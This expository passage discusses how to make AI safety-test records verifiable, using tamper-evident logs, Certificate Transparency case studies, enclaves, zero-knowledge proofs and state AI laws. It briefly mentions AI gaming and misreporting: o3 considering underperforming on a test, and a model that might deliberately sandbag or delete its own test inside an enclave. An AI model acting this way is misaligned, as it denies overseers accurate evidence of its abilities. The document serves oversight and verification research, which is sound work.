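In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey describe a way to protect existing log entries if someone takes over the computer that keeps the log. The logging computer starts with a secret key, which it shares with a trusted computer elsewhere. For each entry, it uses the key to compute an authentication code, a short value that only someone with the key can produce. It then hashes the key to get the next key and erases the old one.

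An attacker who takes over after entry 1,000 finds only the key for entry 1,001. Nobody can feasibly run a hash function backwards, so the attacker cannot recover the key for entry 400 or forge a replacement for that entry. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee called this property "forward integrity" in a 1997 report. The trusted computer still has the first key, so it can recompute all the others and check every code.

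The method can't protect entries written after the takeover, because by then the attacker controls what goes into the log. Only write-once storage or a printer can prevent deletion, but the method makes deletion detectable, even when the attacker wipes the entire log. The logging computer registers each log with the trusted computer when it starts the log, and writes a closing entry when it finishes. If a registered log never arrives, or arrives without its closing entry, the trusted computer detects a problem.

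Registration at the start would suit AI tests. If the developer had to register each of M's runs with an outsider before starting it, stopping a run because it was going badly would leave an opening entry with no result. The rest of the method fits less well, because it assumes that the logging computer can be trusted until the break-in. A developer that wants to falsify its own log holds the first key and can recompute every code.

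### Hash trees

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assumed that the log's keeper may be dishonest from the start and so must keep giving auditors two kinds of proof. An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. A consistency proof shows that today's log contains everything in an earlier version, unchanged and in the same order. A hash chain can supply both, but the auditor must go through all the entries in between. With a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, the auditor has far less to check.

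Say the developer runs M's 200-task test eight times and logs the scores 43, 37, 41, 45, 44, 40, 47 and 42. A real log would hash each entry with SHA-256. To make the sums possible by hand, let each score stand for its own hash, and combine two hashes by taking three times the left one plus seven times the right one and keeping the last two digits. The first pair gives 3 × 43 + 7 × 37 = 388, which becomes 88. Repeating this for each pair, then for pairs of pairs, gives the whole tree:

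| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Single entries | 43, 37, 41, 45, 44, 40, 47, 42 |
| Pairs | 88 (entries 1–2), 38 (3–4), 12 (5–6), 35 (7–8) |
| Fours | 30 (entries 1–4), 81 (5–8) |
| Root | 57 |

The developer publishes only the root, 57.

An auditor later wants to confirm that entry 3 is 41. The developer sends the entry and three hashes: 45 (entry 4), 88 (entries 1–2) and 81 (entries 5–8). The auditor combines 41 with 45 to get 38, then 88 with 38 to get 30, then 30 with 81 to get 57. This matches the published root, so entry 3 is in the log. If the developer had claimed that entry 3 was 31, the same steps would have given 8, then 20, then 27, and the auditor would have seen the mismatch.

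Now suppose the developer had also published a root after the sixth run. That root, 74, combined the hash of the first four entries (30) with the hash of the next two (12). After the eighth run the developer publishes a new root, and the auditor asks for proof that the first six entries have not changed. The developer sends 30, 12 and 35, and the auditor must be able to compute both roots from these hashes. The auditor combines 30 with 12 and gets the old root, 74. Then the auditor combines 12 with 35 to get 81, and 30 with 81 to get the new root, 57.

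If the developer had changed entry 3 to 31 between the two dates, the hash of the first four entries would have become 20 and the new root 27. Sending 20 would reproduce the new root but give 44 instead of 74 for the old one. Sending 30 would reproduce the old root but give 57 instead of 27 for the new one. Either way, the auditor would catch the change without seeing any scores.

The developer could cheat the toy function by changing entry 3 to 31 and entry 4 to 35, which would leave their combined hash at 38. SHA-256 does not have this weakness. Real logs also prefix entries with one byte and combined hashes with another before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a combined hash as an entry. If the entries are as easy to guess as a test score, each should be logged as a commitment with its own random value.

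An inclusion proof needs about log₂ *n* hashes for a log of *n* entries, because each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree. Eight entries need three hashes, and 80 million need 27. For a log of 80 million entries, Crosby and Wallach found that proving a randomly chosen entry was included might take 800 megabytes with a hash chain, but took 3 kilobytes with their tree. The 800 megabytes is the size of 40 million 20-byte hashes, enough for half the log. Their prototype added 1,750 entries a second on one processor core, and 10,500 when other hardware did the signing.

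Their design can also let old records expire. The tree can carry labels as well as hashes, so the log's keeper can remove entries under an agreed rule and prove that it removed nothing else. A developer could use this to delete transcripts at the end of a retention period and show that it deleted none early.

An append-only log exposes tampering only if someone asks for the proofs. Crosby and Wallach write that "Tamper-evidence requires auditing", because a log's keeper who knows that nobody will check an entry can change it without being caught.

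### Why websites needed a public log

When a browser connects to google.com, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to google.com. The signer is a certificate authority, an organisation that is supposed to check who controls the site. Browsers and operating systems come with lists of authorities they trust, and in general any authority on the list can sign a certificate for any site. Site owners used to have no reliable way to find out that an authority had issued a certificate for their site to someone else.

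In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates. According to Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated the intrusion, DigiNotar believed at the end of July that it had contained the breach. On 28 August somebody publicly posted a false certificate for google.com. Attackers had already been using it for weeks to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, almost all in Iran.

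DigiNotar did not know how many other certificates were in circulation because, as the SANS Internet Storm Center noted, somebody had deleted parts of the logs on its servers. The person with the most reason to erase the record of what DigiNotar had signed was able to access it. CCDCOE's *DigiNotar (2011)* puts the known total at 531 and adds that nobody can establish the exact number.

Certificate Transparency was a response to this attack. Before a site starts using a new certificate, the authority normally submits it to logs run by several independent organisations. Each operator returns a signed timestamp as a promise to add the certificate to its log within a set period. Many browsers reject a certificate without timestamps from at least two logs, as Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains.

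Each operator also regularly publishes a signed tree head, which consists of the log's current size, the time and the root, with the operator's signature. Monitors download the new entries, check them against the root and search them for names they care about. Browsers generally accept the timestamp without waiting for an inclusion proof, so that pages load quickly, but anyone who has seen the timestamp can demand the proof later. If the operator can't supply it, that is evidence that the log is not working properly, under IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft of the current specification. (The IETF, or Internet Engineering Task Force, writes the internet's technical standards.)

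The logs do not stop an authority from issuing a false certificate. They make it likely that the site's owner can find out.

### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest operator could create a split view by keeping two versions of a log. It could show browsers the version with a false certificate for google.com, and show Google the version without it. Each version would have its own valid tree, and every proof would verify for the reader who received it.

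The two versions have different roots, however, so the readers can discover the deception by comparing what they received. Ben Laurie, one of Certificate Transparency's designers, pointed this out in an early draft of the standard. The operator also can't merge the versions later. *Transparency Logs via Append-Only Authenticated Dictionaries* describes a property called fork consistency, under which two readers who have seen different histories will always have different roots from then on, so a single comparison is enough to expose the deception, even years afterwards.

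But readers have to make that comparison, and most browser users will never exchange tree heads with anyone. Witnesses can do it for them. A witness stores the last tree head it saw from a log. When the operator presents a new one, the witness requests a consistency proof and countersigns the new tree head only if the proof is valid. Readers ignore any tree head without enough countersignatures.

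If a log has five witnesses and readers require signatures from three, an operator who wants to show two different histories needs at least one dishonest witness, because at least one witness must sign both histories and an honest witness will not. If readers require four signatures, at least three witnesses must sign both, so the operator needs three dishonest witnesses. Requiring more signatures makes fraud harder, but it also means that fewer broken witness servers are enough to halt the log.

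Haber and Stornetta's second timestamping scheme, from 1991, uses a related idea. The document's hash determines which other clients must sign its timestamp, so its owner can't simply choose friends. If half of all clients were willing to lie, a forger would need about 2^60 attempts to find a document whose hash selected 60 liars.

For AI test records, the choice of witnesses matters more than their number. A university, a foreign regulator and a competing developer would be better witnesses than five companies that all sell the developer's models. Since a witness sees only hashes, the developer would not have to reveal results to its competitor.

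### Symantec and 1.1.1.1

On 14 September 2015, Thawte, a brand of the security company Symantec, issued a pre-certificate (the version an authority logs before it issues the real certificate) for google.com that Google had not requested. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reported that Google found it in the public logs, one of which a competing authority ran. Google's Chrome browser had required logging since January for "extended validation" certificates, which authorities issue after more thorough checks.

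After an investigation, Symantec disclosed that it had issued 23 test certificates without the knowledge of the domains' owners, who included Google and the browser company Opera. Google's staff then checked the logs again and found several more within a few minutes. Symantec carried out another audit and reported a further 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered (Sleevi, 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*).

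Outsiders could tell that Symantec's account was incomplete because they had a list that Symantec did not control, the kind of check that was missing for Llama 4. But Chrome did not yet require logging for ordinary certificates, so the logs did not reveal most of the certificates at issue, and Symantec had to find those itself, under pressure. Google closed this gap by requiring Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016, and said that Chrome might otherwise show users a warning page. It also asked for an outside audit of several points, including whether Symantec's internal logs were reasonably protected against tampering.

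The second case went worse. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said they were for internal testing and that someone had entered the wrong address. All 12 appeared in the public logs, but Cloudflare missed them for about 18 months.

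Cloudflare was better placed to notice than almost anyone, because it operates logs and sells a monitoring service that alerts customers to unexpected certificates. But the service did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Cloudflare also had too many names and certificates for its staff to review the alerts by hand, and it had not turned alerts on for all its domains because they were so noisy.

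Outsiders were the first to notice the certificates. Someone posted about a suspicious one on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare then received two reports through its programme for security researchers and misjudged both. It did not respond until 3 September, the day that Youfu Zhang (2025) described the certificates in *Incident Report* on a public mailing list. Cloudflare has found no evidence that anyone misused them.

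Even this late discovery involved some luck. Microsoft's default list of trusted certificate authorities included Fina, but those of Chrome, Firefox, Apple and Android did not. Most programs that look up addresses do not require certificates to be logged, so they would still have accepted the certificates if Fina had not logged them.

Reading the logs also takes a lot of bandwidth. According to the work on append-only dictionaries, a site's owner has to download every certificate in the log to be sure of finding all those in the site's name. If 30 million owners did this, a log's server would have to send 99.5 gigabytes a second. Most owners instead rely on a few monitoring services, and a gap in one can affect everyone who depends on it.

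### Proposals to log what AI systems do

Several proposals from 2026 apply these methods to AI systems. Two deal with AI agents, which are models that use tools and take actions over many steps. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) records each tool call an agent makes, the rules that applied to it, any human approval and the result. *Right to History* (Jing Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program that logs what agents do on a person's own computer. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) deals with regulated work that uses AI, such as clinical trials. It proposes a signed record of fixed size for each step, so that a record's length does not reveal what kind of step it was.

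| Proposal | Who holds the log | Reported time per entry |
|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | The agent's operator, with hashes on a public blockchain | 48 microseconds |
| PunkGo | The computer's owner | 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds |
| Kao | The organisation doing the work, with hashes sent to an outside log | 28 microseconds |

The designs can't be ranked by speed from these figures, because the computers and workloads differ. Speed is no obstacle, though, since a model's reply or a tool call usually takes far longer than any of these times. Storage needs are also small. The flight recorder uses 512 bytes per action, compared with 272 for a plain text log. PunkGo may need more work before it can handle large test programmes, because its current code loads the whole tree for every new entry, and Zhang found a test with 100,000 entries impractical.

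Bindschaedler and colleagues also tested what each layer of their design can detect. They edited, deleted and reordered entries at ten places in a synthetic log of 10,000. A hash chain alone caught every reordering and nine in ten of the edits and deletions. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. Adding hash trees caught those too. The system detected forks, in which the operator keeps two complete histories, only when the recorder also published hashes on a blockchain. It then caught all the tampering tested, which mostly confirms that the software works as the mathematics predicts.

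AI test records do not require a blockchain. According to the researchers, its advantage is that two parties in a dispute need not have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. An AI developer and its regulator can agree on an auditor before the first test, in which case a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be simpler and cheaper.

All three proposals are for recording AI systems in live use, not safety tests. Bindschaedler and colleagues did replay five runs from a software-engineering benchmark through their recorder, so adapting it to tests would take little technical work. The content of the records would need to change more. The flight recorder deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it. A safety auditor would want that reasoning, since OpenAI's o3 considered underperforming on a test and this was visible only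 in its reasoning.

PunkGo has a similar gap, since it does not log actions that it blocks for exceeding the agent's permissions. If M tried to read a file of passwords and failed, the permanent log would not record the attempt, which would be one of the most important events of the test. Zhang says that logging refusals could be an optional extension. PunkGo also does not protect against the owner of the computer, who can stop the program and rebuild the whole tree. That is reasonable when the owner wants to monitor an agent, but in a safety test the owner is the developer, whose honesty is in question.

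Work at the IETF may provide common formats. One draft proposes a hash-chained log for AI agents, but Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it has no hash trees and no evaluation, and anyone can submit such a draft. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), an IETF working group set up in 2022 to deal mainly with software, is a better fit for test results. In its design, a supplier signs a statement about a product, such as a list of a program's components. A separate transparency service checks the signature against its rules, adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a receipt proving the statement was included. A buyer can ask for the receipt along with the product.

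A developer could use SCITT to register a statement that a model with a given hash scored 41 on a given test. By late 2025, the group's main architecture document was in the last stages of IETF approval. The design does not establish whether a statement is true, and it leaves others to decide which statements a supplier must register.

### What would play the browser's part

A log provides no evidence about entries that nobody submitted. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as a non-goal for their recorder, because an action that bypasses the recording software leaves no trace. A developer could even run all eight of M's tests, look at the scores, and only then build a log containing just the lowest four, and its tree would still be valid.

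Defenders of transparency logs can reply that certificates have the same problem and browsers largely solve it. A certificate authority can sign a certificate without logging it, but most people's browsers will reject it, so it is nearly useless.

That reply depends on certificates having to reach a browser to be of any use. A developer doesn't have to show an unwelcome test result to anyone. If M scores 43 in its first run and 38 in its second, the developer would like to publish only the 38. If readers refuse to believe unlogged scores, the developer will log the 38, but it will log the 43 only if it has to register the run before it knows the score.

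The gatekeeper therefore has to control something the developer needs at the start of a run, and test questions are the most promising candidate. An outside body could keep M's 200 tasks on its own server and release them only after the developer had logged the start of a run and the hash of the model. LMArena was in almost this position with Llama 4, since Meta could get votes only through LMArena's website. The outside body would need new tasks for each run, because a developer that had seen the old ones could repeat the test in private. The developer could still practise on similar tasks of its own, and the arrangement would not cover red-teaming, which has no fixed questions to withhold. Computer chips that can attest which programs they ran might cover more kinds of test.

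At a later stage, regulators, cloud companies and large customers could refuse any model that came without a logged test plan and logged results, much as medical journals refuse unregistered trials. This would expose a developer that logged five runs and reported only one, but it wouldn't expose a developer that kept the first four out of the log.

A gatekeeper also has to be willing to refuse. Google could threaten Symantec because websites could easily buy certificates elsewhere, so Chrome's users would lose little. A cloud company that turned away a leading AI model would lose customers to rivals that offered it, and some of the largest cloud companies develop such models or have invested in the companies that do. A government, or a group of large buyers that adopt the same rule, is in a stronger position to refuse.

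Someone would still have to read the log to find problems. Google recognised the false certificate in 2015 because it had Google's name on it. A public log of AI tests would contain mostly hashes, since the transcripts are confidential, and outsiders cannot tell from a hash that something is wrong. The public could count the runs and check their dates, but only an auditor with the right to open any entry, and to choose entries without the developer's help, could find out what a run had scored.

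## Evaluations run in attested hardware or with cryptographic proofs

An append-only log cannot detect a score that was false when it was recorded. If the developer of the invented model M runs the 200 hacking tasks on a weaker model and logs "31 of 200" under M's name, every later check of the log will succeed. Two techniques can link a score to a particular model and test. One uses chips that sign a statement of which software they are running, and the other uses mathematical proofs that a calculation is correct.

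### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner should be unable to read or change. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data.

An auditor also needs to know which software is inside. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads, from the firmware up to the test program. It then signs the hashes with this key to produce the attestation.

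Before sending anything secret, the auditor checks that the manufacturer has vouched for the chip's key, that the hashes match the expected software, and that the attestation includes a random number the auditor has just supplied. The random number stops the developer from replaying an old attestation. The attestation also contains a fresh public key, which the auditor can use to encrypt the test questions so that only this enclave can decrypt them.

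A hash is of little use if nobody knows what software it belongs to. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that reproducible builds solve this problem, because anyone can compile the published source code and get an identical file with an identical hash. The chip maker's firmware is closed source, so everyone has to trust that layer.

### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to run safety tests in an enclave. In M's case, the developer would encrypt M's weights (the numbers that training produces) and upload them. The auditor would do the same with the 200 tasks and the code that runs and scores them. The enclave would decrypt both uploads and run the test in a sandbox, so that neither party's code could interfere with the enclave's own. It would also compute one hash of the weights and another of the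 tasks and code together.

The enclave releases a single overall score. The chip signs a statement that ties this score to the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the hashes of the enclave's software, and the enclave publishes the statement in a transparency log. The developer never sees the tasks, and the auditor never sees the weights. (The paper's pseudocode leaves the score out of the values that the chip signs, although the text includes it. Anyone building the system would need to put it back.)

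Releasing only a score protects the secrets well but hides the transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues had to read transcripts to discover that half the tasks in a customer-service benchmark were flawed. An enclave could send encrypted transcripts to the auditor if the developer agreed.

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which could not use graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run language models. Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries) and ToxicChat (toxic requests). They ran the same prompts without an enclave for comparison. Speeds are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

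| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | 4 cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives the overhead as 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, but that figure is for ordinary processor cores. Most of the enclave's extra cost came from doing without a GPU. The enclave slowed the cores by only a tenth, but it roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine.

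Limited memory also forced the researchers to quantise the model, which means storing its weights less precisely. In their design, an enclave can quantise the model and sign a statement linking the hashes of the original and compressed versions. This proves where the compressed model came from, but not that it performs as well as the original. The full model did better on MMLU, partly because of its greater precision. If the compressed model were tested for dangerous abilities, a similar gap would make the full model look safer than it is.

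### Enclaves with GPUs

Newer GPUs have enclave features of their own, which makes it practical to test commercial models. Google DeepMind announced such a test in August 2026, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The test ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on a single Nvidia H100. MLCommons, an organisation that runs AI benchmarks, supplied prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, encrypted them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute supplied a second private set of prompts. A 2024 pilot by some of the same people had used the tiny GPT-2 model and five rows of data.

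Both sides had to approve all the code before the enclave would run it. Because the code may itself be a trade secret, Trask and colleagues let either side black out parts of it. Software then confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and graded them. The paper describes the set-up but reports no scores.

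According to the paper, the pilot fell short of its design in several ways. Rewriting Gemini's proprietary code to use only listed functions would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect. Outsiders could not reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system. Google also ran the cloud and the service that verified the attestations, so AVERI still had to trust Google for part of its protection against the company. The setup was still better than a contract alone, which would have left the prompts readable on Google's machines.

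An auditor may want to examine a model's internal calculations as well as its answers, because the calculations may reveal abilities that the model does not display. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, proposes combining an enclave with a standard interface that lets auditors take measurements inside the model without seeing its weights, and a controlled exit that limits how much data they can take away. The paper offers three set-ups that distribute trust differently between the parties. It describes the enclave hardware as ready for use, but the interface still needs to be built and tested.

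*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a trial of a similar arrangement, in which the think tank Pour Demain ran tests on enclaves from Tinfoil, the company that published the post. The main model, GLM-5.1, has about 744 billion weights and ran across eight GPUs. Enclave protection slowed it by 5–7% in ordinary use, and slowed models by 33–38% while a tool copied out their internal signals.

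Those percentages compare runs with the same tool attached, so they leave out the slowdown from the tool, which prevents a shortcut that normally keeps the GPU from waiting for instructions. In the post's detailed timings, a job took 0.445 seconds in ordinary use, 1.567 seconds with the tool, and 2.168 seconds with the tool in an enclave. Inspecting a model securely therefore took nearly five times as long as running it normally, mostly because of the tool rather than the enclave. That slowdown is manageable for a test of 200 tasks.

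Faster chips may not reduce the share of performance lost to the enclave. Phala, another vendor, measured losses of 13–22% for some models on Nvidia's newer B300 and found that the relative loss was growing, because the GPU had become faster while the encrypted path for data had not. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of verification researchers in May, current enclaves are also generally unsuitable for the most powerful models, because those models' weights fill several terabytes.

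### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the secret information it depends on. In an evaluation, a developer can prove that it has weights with a particular hash and that these weights give a particular answer to a particular question, and readers don't have to trust any chip to check the proof.

The developer first turns the model's calculation into a long list of small equations. Take a fragment with weights 2 and 3 and inputs 4 and 5. It multiplies each weight by its input and keeps a running total:

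0 + 2 × 4 = 8

8 + 3 × 5 = 23

A developer who claims that the total is 24 violates at least one equation. The proof system condenses the list of equations into a short proof. A reader can check this proof without seeing the weights, and a cheat has almost no chance of forging it. Further equations cover the computation of the weights' hash, so the developer cannot use one model for the answer and another for the hash.

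South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built an early version for many kinds of model. The cost depended on the number of operations:

| Model | Weights | Time to prove one output | Time to check it | Size of the proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 390 MB |
| Small sequence model (LSTM) | 29,000 | 35 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 4.1 GB |
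| Image generator | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 16 GB |
| Small language model (nanoGPT) | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 2.7 seconds | 219 GB |

The size of the proving key, the file a developer needs to make proofs, limited which models the researchers could handle. The language model had a quarter as many weights as the image generator but took about 20 times as long to prove. It also needed a separate proof for each token, so a 100-token answer would take 77 hours of computing. Several computers could share that work, because the developer can run the model normally first and then prove the tokens in any order.

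Proofs have since become much faster to generate. *ZKTorch* (2025) covered every model in an industry benchmark for small devices and tested a language model with 7 billion weights. *Sable* (2026) compares recent systems by proving time per weight per token, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second). zkLLM (2024) took 30.2 picoseconds, or about 0.4 seconds a token for a model with 13 billion weights. Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds, or 15 to 24 milliseconds a token for a model with 32 billion weights. Part of the gain comes from a faster GPU, and Sable does not yet hide the weights. FlashProve (2026) does hide them and takes 0.56 picoseconds for each weight in use.

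At 20 milliseconds a token, proving a full test becomes feasible for a mid-sized model. If M had 32 billion weights and wrote 50,000 tokens on each of its 200 tasks, one GPU would take about 56 hours to prove all ten million tokens. That estimate is probably optimistic, because FlashProve's figure is for texts of about 1,000 tokens and longer transcripts add work. The largest models would take many times longer.

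A proof of M's calculations is not enough for a hacking test, because M's next step depends on how the practice network responds, and the proof does not establish that the network really gave those responses. South and colleagues describe the same problem for programming tests, where the developer would also have to prove what happened when the model's code ran. With an enclave, the auditor can put the practice network inside along with M.

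### Checking the model in use

A score tied to a hash is useful to customers only if they get the model with that hash. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a developer may gain from swapping versions, because the version that does best in an audit may not be the one that sells best. South and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars behaved differently in emissions tests. Meta's advertised score for Llama 4 Maverick likewise came from a version it had not released.

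Schnabl and colleagues also propose running the deployed model in an enclave. The enclave would compare the model's hash with the one in the published audit, shut down if they differ, and sign each reply. The developer would have to serve all its customers from enclaves. South and colleagues instead suggest spot checks, in which a customer challenges a particular answer and the developer has to prove that the audited weights can produce it.

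Spot checks have to allow for rounding. GPUs may add the same numbers in different orders, so an honest provider can get slightly different results from the same model. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes random audits that tolerate these differences. The provider publishes a commitment to its model at full precision. When it answers a request, it also commits to the scores the model gave the candidates for each token.

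The auditor sends requests that look like any customer's and identifies itself only after receiving the answers. The provider must then recalculate each answer at full precision, with the same tokens, and prove how far the two sets of probabilities differ. The difference exceeded 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 0.017% of tokens when the researchers ran Llama 3 70B honestly, 1.7% when they used less precise arithmetic, and 11% when they substituted the 8B model.

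With thresholds that should wrongly flag fewer than one honest request in 100,000, a single audited request exposed a substituted model 42–99% of the time. It exposed the cheaper arithmetic 1.3–10.3% of the time. Even a low rate is enough if the auditor sends many requests. Suppose the provider cheats on 10% of requests and an audit detects 1% of those. The number of audits needed for a 95% chance of at least one detection is

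N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.10 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000

If an audit detects 42% of the cheating, as in the worst result for substitution, about 70 audits are enough. In practice, to avoid accusing honest providers, Guo and colleagues would accuse a provider only after four flags among a day's 3,000 audits. A provider whose cheating is hard to detect would then be accused on about one day in three, and would be very unlikely to go a month without being accused.

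The scheme reduced the provider's output by 1% or less. Proving an audited answer took 400 to 900 times as long as producing it, but a large provider would have to prove only a tiny share of its answers. Guo and colleagues present the scheme as independent of trusted hardware, although their prototype makes its proofs in an Intel enclave. A version with zero-knowledge proofs would remove that dependence but would take more computation.

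IMMACULATE is suited to catching providers that cheat to save money, and its guarantees assume cheating on at least 10% of requests. A safety regulator may worry about rarer cheating, such as serving one favoured customer a version of M without safeguards. If that version handled one request in 100,000, a day's 3,000 audits would have only a 3% chance of including one of its answers. Random requests from the public would also never reach a model that the developer uses only internally.

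A hash of the weights also stays the same when the developer changes the system prompt, the settings or any filters. For example, OpenAI first tried to limit GPT-4o's sycophancy by changing the system prompt. The commitment should therefore cover these too, and the developer would then have to repeat the tests after each change or explain why the old results still applied. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that signs a model's outputs so that others can trace them to specific weights, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*.

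### Weak tests, repeated runs and the chip maker

Attestation shows which test ran but doesn't show whether the test was good. Luck and colleagues find that cryptographic certification schemes can fail when their assumptions do not hold. A model that deliberately underperforms would get a valid signature on its low score. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would halt if a model tampered with its own test. That seems too optimistic, because in their account the chip hashes software as it loads, and the model could delete a test after that.

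A developer that has the questions can run the test in five enclaves and publish the lowest score with a genuine signature. Letting the auditor keep the questions defends against this, because the auditor must then take part in each run and can count them. The auditor can also reuse the questions, unlike those released from an outside server, because the developer never sees them. Whoever hosts the enclave can still switch it off partway through a run, so the log should record when each run starts.

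Enclaves also move trust from the developer to the chip maker. Researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves without the manufacturer's help, although Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company and the manufacturer would have to collude to defeat one. Someone who extracted a chip's signing key could sign any score. Enclaves give limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the machine, and in a safety test, the party with a motive to cheat may own the data centre.

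An auditor can refuse chips with known faults, because the attestation identifies the firmware version. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest repeating a test on chips from different makers, so that a forger would have to defeat them all to fake the score. However, this makes the secrets easier to steal, since one faulty chip is enough to leak them. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that needs no chip trusted by both sides. The system repeats calculations on separate hardware and relies on guards and inspectors to make sure the equipment is installed correctly.

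### Letting the auditor into the building

If inspectors have to visit anyway, the developer could let the auditor work on site. This protects the weights about as well as an enclave does, provided that the auditor cannot copy files. The auditor can also gather evidence that no enclave would contain, for example by asking why somebody stopped a run, reading an engineer's note about a deleted test, or talking to a contractor who split a forbidden request across several messages. An enclave runs only code that both sides approved beforehand, so it is poorly suited to investigating unexpected findings.

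Enclaves do not yet save much human effort either. Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review, not computing costs, as the main bottleneck. A developer and an auditor who can agree on those could probably also arrange for the auditor to work on a laptop at the developer's office.

The visit protects the auditor's own secrets less well, because questions that run on the developer's ordinary computers may end up in its records and later in its training data. Bucknall and colleagues add that tests relevant to national security may themselves contain dangerous information. A government with classified hacking tasks has a good reason to want an enclave, and so does an auditor whose private questions took years to write.

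A signature or proof that readers can check themselves also helps those who distrust the auditor, who might include a foreign government. After the auditor leaves, only a continuing check can reveal that the developer has replaced the model.

For most records of M's testing, visiting the developer would be cheaper and more informative than using enclaves or proofs. Enclaves and proofs are worth their cost when the test questions are secret, when readers are distrustful, or when the model in use needs to be checked. The developer has to cooperate in every case, whether by opening an office or by loading its weights into an enclave. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes access to model internals and internal test results as "highly limited".

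## State frontier AI laws in New York, California and Illinois

An auditor can read only the records a developer has kept. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, partly addressed this problem. It required the largest developers to keep records of their safety tests until five years after they withdrew the model, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests. An amendment signed in March 2026 repealed that text.

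New York's amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026. Both laws apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which they call frontier developers. Most duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois adopted a similar law, Senate Bill 315, in July 2026.

### The clause that disappeared

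The original text, archived by AGORA as *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required a developer to record the specific tests it had used to assess a model, and their results, before deploying it. The record had to have "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". For the invented model M, that would mean the 200 hacking tasks or a description good enough to rebuild them, the settings, the scoring rule and the score. If the developer released M in January 2027 and withdrew it in January 2030, it would have to keep these records until January 2035.

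The clause covered only tests "used in" an assessment that the act or the developer's own safety protocol required, so a developer could have argued that earlier trial runs were not covered. It also gave nobody a right to read the records, and the state's right to request the safety protocol did not extend to the test results. Still, the clause would have made it unlawful to destroy the evidence behind a safety claim while the model was on the market.

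The amendments also removed other useful provisions. The original act required developers to keep a dated record of every revision to their safety protocol, much as a clinical trial registry keeps old versions of an entry. It also prohibited knowing "omissions", as well as false statements, in the documents it required. The amended act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith, but doesn't mention omissions. A court could still find a selective summary misleading, but the attorney general would have a harder case to make.

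The third change narrows the meaning of "deploy". In the 2025 text, the word included most of a developer's own use of a model, so the test records had to exist before employees started using M. In the amended text, a developer deploys a model only by making it available to a third party.

The amendment, New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, leaves one duty to retain records. A developer may redact parts of the documents it must publish, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety. If it does, it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

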